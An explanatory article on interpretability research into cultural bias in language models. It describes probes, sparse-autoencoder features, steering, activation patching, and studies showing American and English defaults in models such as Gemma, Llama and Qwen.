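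The probe in step 2 scored 53.2% on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, where guessing would score 4.5%. This suggests that the model contained a good deal of information about which customs belong to which countries. Most of the probe's errors were between neighbouring or related countries. A perfect score was impossible because a statement such as "tea is popular" is true of many places.

Step 4 uses *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability p is:

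H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose a feature is active on 80 of 100 statements about Japan and 5 of 100 about Mexico. It is active on 42.5% of all the statements, so someone who doesn't know which country a statement is about has H(0.425) = 0.984 bits of uncertainty about whether the feature is active. Someone who knows the country has H(0.8) = 0.722 bits for Japan and H(0.05) = 0.286 for Mexico, an average of 0.504. The feature therefore provides 0.984 − 0.504 = 0.48 bits of information about the country, where 1 bit would identify it every time.

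A feature that was active on 80 statements about each country wouldn't help distinguish them, so the researchers would drop it. This makes sense for their purpose, but it means that the audit can't find a category that the model applies to everyone. In Khanuja and colleagues' invented example, a feature for breakfast is equally active for Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom, so they leave it out. Breakfast was also Pike's example of a category that a culture supplies. If a model forced every society's morning meal into an American idea of breakfast, this method would discard the evidence.

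### How an answer gets a nationality

Step 6 measures similarity with the cosine, which is 1 if two sets of features point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In the invented example, three features remain. The table gives each country's average activations and the similarity of its prototype to two answers. The first answer, "a warm cup of tea", activates only the tea feature. The second activates none of the three, and the same formula gives its similarities.

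| Country | Rice | Baseball | Tea | Similarity to the tea answer | Similarity to an answer with no active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.67 | 0 | 1.67 | −0.28 | −0.14 |
| United States | 0 | 4.33 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.26 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.96 | −0.16 |

With the real prototypes, 33.1% of Gemma's answers were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom. An even spread would give each country about 4.5%. Khanuja and colleagues report similar trends in the other models they tested, a smaller Gemma and a Llama.

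The last column of the table shows one reason to treat these shares with caution. In the example, an answer with no cultural content counts as American because the American statements activate the features least. The same could happen with the real prototypes if the selected features are weakest for the United States. Researchers could check by scoring a text without cultural content, such as a multiplication table.

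The prompts may also have favoured Britain and the United States. The 24 printed prompts include requests to explain photosynthesis to a five-year-old, which needs no cultural content, and to tell the story of the *Titanic*. Because the *Titanic* was a British ship bound for New York, a good account of it ought to resemble those two countries.

The list of countries also affects the result. At least 12 of the 22 labels are Western in the broad sense, so an even spread would already be about 55% Western. England and Scotland have their own labels in addition to the United Kingdom's, but no country in sub-Saharan Africa or South America has one, so a story set in Nigeria would have to count as something else. The result is good evidence that Gemma's unprompted answers lean towards English-speaking countries, but the exact percentages depend on the researchers' choices.

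The features also suggest how the model groups countries. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a feature that seems to respond to olives and olive oil. China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand share several, including one for places in China. If that description is right, the model represents Thailand partly through China, which would be a coarse grouping like those in skewed category lists. The most distinctive features for Russia concern sanctions and diplomacy, whereas those for France and Italy include food. This probably reflects English-language news coverage of Russia more than Russians' own descriptions of their lives.

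### Drawing out knowledge that a model doesn't use

Khanuja and colleagues next used the prototypes to *steer* the model. For Thailand, for example, they subtracted the average prototype of the other 21 countries from Thailand's, converted the difference into a change in the model's internal state, and added it as the model wrote. They compared the resulting answers with answers to an ordinary prompt that included "I am from Thailand". Two other models judged which answer was more faithful to the culture and which mentioned rarer things.

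For Gemma 2 9B, steering beat naming the country in 48% of comparisons on faithfulness and lost in 24%. On rarity, it won 53% and lost 17%. Combining the two methods worked even better. Steering pushes the model in a general direction without supplying recipes or customs, so if a little-known Thai custom appears in a steered answer, the model must already have learned it. This is evidence that some of the model's failures come from not using what it has learned.

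The size of the improvement is less certain. For each country, the researchers chose the lowest steering strength at which steered answers scored higher than answers to the prompt that named the country. If they used the same prompts to choose the strength and to compare the answers, the comparison favoured steering. No Thai readers judged the answers, and a model acting as judge might give a higher score to a story crammed with temples and spices. Khanuja and colleagues warn that too much steering could produce caricatures.

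Steering also failed for some countries. Answers steered toward Egypt won only 5 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, they won 13 and lost 5. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the features contained knowledge about Egypt but weren't enough on their own to identify the country.

### What changes when a prompt names a country

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) studied social customs instead of creative writing. Its test, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. A language model wrote the scenarios from the Cultural Atlas, a website run by the Australian broadcaster SBS that describes how people in each country behave. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model being tested has to say what the host should do. According to the Atlas, a host in Indonesia should put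 it aside to open later.

The researchers tested three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They used two other models to classify whether the advice matched the documented custom, and the results matched human annotators' judgments about 86% of the time.

When the prompt named no country, the advice matched the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often than those of the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. The models could therefore give advice that fit many of the other customs, but didn't do so by default. As with kinship terms, multiple-choice questions missed most of the bias. When the models chose between two options and no country was named, the gap was much smaller, and Gemma had none.

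The default consists of specific habits. Arif and colleagues read 45 answers that conflicted with local custom, and 44 of them recommended a particular behavior, such as calling a colleague by their first name, filling a silence in a meeting, or treating a 15-minute delay as unprofessional.

To look for the default inside the models, the researchers recorded the state just before the answer began, with and without the sentence that named the country. They measured how far the sentence moved the state, where the bars stand for the length of the list of numbers as a vector:

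shift = ‖state with country − state without‖ / ‖state without‖

If a model already assumes a country, naming that country should change little. Naming the United States caused the smallest shift of all 75 countries in all three models, at 52% to 73% of the average for the 70 countries outside the English-speaking group. Canada and the United Kingdom were always among the four countries with the smallest shifts, but New Zealand ranked only 31st in Gemma. The default is centred on the United States and doesn't extend equally to all English-speaking countries, or to all Western ones.

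Countries with a larger shift also gained more from being named (a correlation of 0.49 to 0.65), even without the five English-speaking countries (0.40 to 0.59). However, these results are correlations, and each country had its own scenarios, so the American scenarios may have moved the state less because of their topics. Putting all 75 country names into the same set of scenarios would rule this out.

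The states also reflect some real differences between societies. Countries with similar states tended to have similar answers on the World Values Survey, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.52 across the 43 countries in both sets. Geography explains some of this, but correlations of 0.23 to 0.44 remained after controlling for it.

### Knowledge that a false claim overrides

In another experiment, Arif and colleagues named the country and added a false claim about it, such as that people there open presents immediately. Llama's advice then matched the real custom 17.6% of the time, Gemma's 16.2% and Qwen's 42.9%. The models' advice matched the real custom despite the false claim more often for the five English-speaking countries than for the others, by 8.0 to 16.6 percentage points.

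A model takes in information from earlier words through a mechanism called *attention*. The researchers blocked attention to the false sentence to find out whether the models had lost the knowledge or only ignored it. The table shows how often the advice matched the real custom, split by whether the model had answered correctly when the prompt gave only the country.

| Answer when only the country was given | False claim | Llama | Gemma |
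|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Readable | 25.5% | 17.6% |
| Correct | Blocked | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| Wrong | Readable | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Wrong | Blocked | 13.9% | 25.8% |

Blocking attention to the false claim mostly restored correct answers when the model had the custom right to begin with, but did little otherwise. However, leaving the claim out of the prompt had almost the same effect. Llama's advice was right 58.8% of the time without the claim and 58.0% with attention to it blocked. An auditor without access to the network's internals could therefore have reached much the same conclusion.

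Internal access did show where the claim takes effect. Blocking it in four of Llama's 32 layers gave 73% of the full improvement, and blocking it in six of Gemma's 48 gave 86%. True and false claims took effect at the same depth, and there was little sign that either model compared them with its stored knowledge.

This affects the choice of remedy. When the researchers trained the models on correct answers about each country, their advice based on the country alone improved, but they became easier to mislead. When the prompt contained a false claim, their advice matched the real custom only 4% to 15% of the time. Adding training examples that corrected false claims raised this to between 85% and 92%, and the improvement carried over to countries that weren't in the training data. However, the models also followed true claims slightly less often.

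### Features that predict an answer without controlling it

Ideally, an auditor could find one feature for a cultural habit and switch it off. Arif and colleagues found a promising candidate in Qwen, a feature that was active in 89% of the answers that resisted a false claim and 37% of those that didn't. In a random pair with one answer of each kind, the feature is more active in the one that resists about 83% of the time.

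The researchers then changed the feature while Qwen wrote 200 answers. Without any change, Qwen resisted the false claim 46.2% of the time. Switching the feature off made no difference, and switching it on raised the figure only to 49.5%. Tripling its strength had no further effect. The interventions clearly did affect the model, since they changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers. Arif and colleagues conclude that the decision is spread across many parts of the state and that this feature mostly reflects it.

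Khanuja and colleagues may have had more success with steering because they changed many features in many layers at once. Even if an auditor finds that a feature for American manners is active while a model gives American advice, the feature may have little to do with why the model gave that advice.

### English words and English categories

Researchers also debate whether multilingual models work in English internally. They can turn the state at a middle layer directly into words, as if the network ended there. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) showed that, in models trained mainly on English, this often produces English words even when the prompt is in another language. One possible explanation is that these models use English concepts internally and translate them at the end.

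Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated the choice of language from the content. They used texts that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. Their method had three steps:

1. They recorded the state at the end of the prompt in the successful translation.
2. They copied it into the unsuccessful one, at one layer at a time, and let the model continue.
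3. They repeated this with the state from a successful translation of a different text. If that works equally well, the effect can't come from the content.

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying a state at layer 16 switched the output to English, whichever text the state came from. The state's content began to matter at layer 17. On a reading test, copying a state from the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with states from other questions never rose much above chance. Copying switched the output to most other languages only at layers 22 to 24. A Qwen and a Llama model showed these effects in the same order but at different depths.

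Qian and Scherrer call the early signal an English default. The copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the experiment alone doesn't prove that a model writing Norwegian passes through English first. But it shows that a signal for English can be separate from the content. English words in the middle layers may therefore indicate which language the model is preparing to write in, without showing how it categorizes things.

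In Qian and Scherrer's experiments, features again failed to control the output language. An average of the successful states switched the output to English in most cases, but no set of features they tried could do so. A small set of features described the difference between Norwegian and Swedish well, but changing those features didn't switch the language.

Other work suggests that many internal representations are shared between languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million features in a small Llama model and found only 540 that were specific to one of 15 languages. Most of those were in the middle to late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers.

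Features that a model shares across languages can still represent English categories. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde, 2025) translated formal English definitions of concepts such as "author" into French and Chinese, and kept only the features active in both English and a translation. For short definitions, the features shared by English and French matched a list of equivalent concepts better than the English features alone did (a correlation of 0.39 versus 0.09). But every text began as an English definition, so the shared features could reflect how English divides up concepts.

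Kinship terms would allow a better test. Suppose the middle layers produce the word "uncle" while a model is writing in Mandarin. If the internal state at those layers still distinguishes a father's elder brother from his younger brother, "uncle" is only the nearest English word for a Mandarin category. If it does not, the model is using the English category, even if it later produces a Mandarin term.

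A researcher could describe each relative in Mandarin without using the kinship term, then train a probe to tell a father's elder brothers from his younger ones. The descriptions should vary in wording, or the probe might only detect the word "elder". To check whether the model uses the distinction, the researcher could copy the model's internal state for an elder brother into a prompt about a younger one and see whether the answer changes from *shūshu* to *bófù*.

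### Whose categories the tools use

A probe can detect only the categories in its labels. If researchers train it on countries, it will divide the model's internal states by country, even if the model mainly groups people by religion, wealth or whether they live in a city. Khanuja and colleagues point out that their method would work with other labels, such as regions or communities. Someone would still have to choose them, so a list of countries can be an imposed etic in a probe, just as it can in a survey. A bottom-up alternative is to group the states without labels, then show the texts in each group to people from the societies concerned and ask what, if anything, the texts have in common.

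The choice of statements also affects which features are selected. When Khanuja and colleagues used only the original CANDLE statements on the smaller Gemma model, they selected 4,473 features, of which only 888 were also selected with the full data. The most informative features were largely the same. Many of the others had probably responded to the country's name, which appeared in every CANDLE statement. Adding GPT-4.1's statements reduced that problem, but the prototypes then depended partly on another model's descriptions of each culture.

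Two dictionaries of features for the same network can also divide its states differently, because training starts from random numbers. A feature for "Asian culture" in one may have no exact match in the other. Dictionaries also reproduce the states imperfectly. By Qian and Scherrer's measure, where 1 is perfect, the dictionaries for Gemma scored at least 0.90, but those for Llama scored only 0.26 to 0.55. If a search of a Llama dictionary finds no feature for a cultural distinction, the distinction may still be in the part of the network's states that the dictionary does not reproduce.

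Features come without names, so researchers often have another model describe them. Andrylie and colleagues tested such descriptions by having a model use them to predict whether a feature would be active in new text. The predictions were right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The published descriptions of two features specific to English never mention English. One refers to conversation and storytelling, and the other to formal or factual writing. The model that wrote them seems to have treated English as the default language of text, and an audit is meant to detect defaults of this kind.

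Some automatic descriptions of features are no help. O'Reilly and colleagues list three features that remained for "author" after they combined English and Chinese. The descriptions of these features concern the letter N, numerical outputs and the string "Sant".

A newer tool doesn't need a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an internal state of the model under study in words and a second to reconstruct the state from the description. The descriptions can mention what the model has inferred about its user, such as gender or occupation, so they might also reveal that it has assumed the user is American, without a researcher having to supply a list of countries. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful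 descriptions. Both models also start as copies of the one under study, so the descriptions may use the same categories that an auditor wants to question.

Leading laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining networks completely. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to more practical problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports a similar change by Anthropic's team. Lindsey argues that newer models can do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, which makes it more urgent to improve, test and use tools that inspect activations directly.

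The cultural studies also cover only small models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Arif and colleagues note that larger or proprietary models may resist false claims more often. Outside researchers can't examine a model's internal states unless its developer gives them access, but they can test some internal findings through the model's answers. For example, if a small model's states suggest that it defaults to an American user, researchers can ask a larger model the same questions with and without "I am from the United States". If the larger model has the same default, adding that sentence should change its answers less than naming any other country does.
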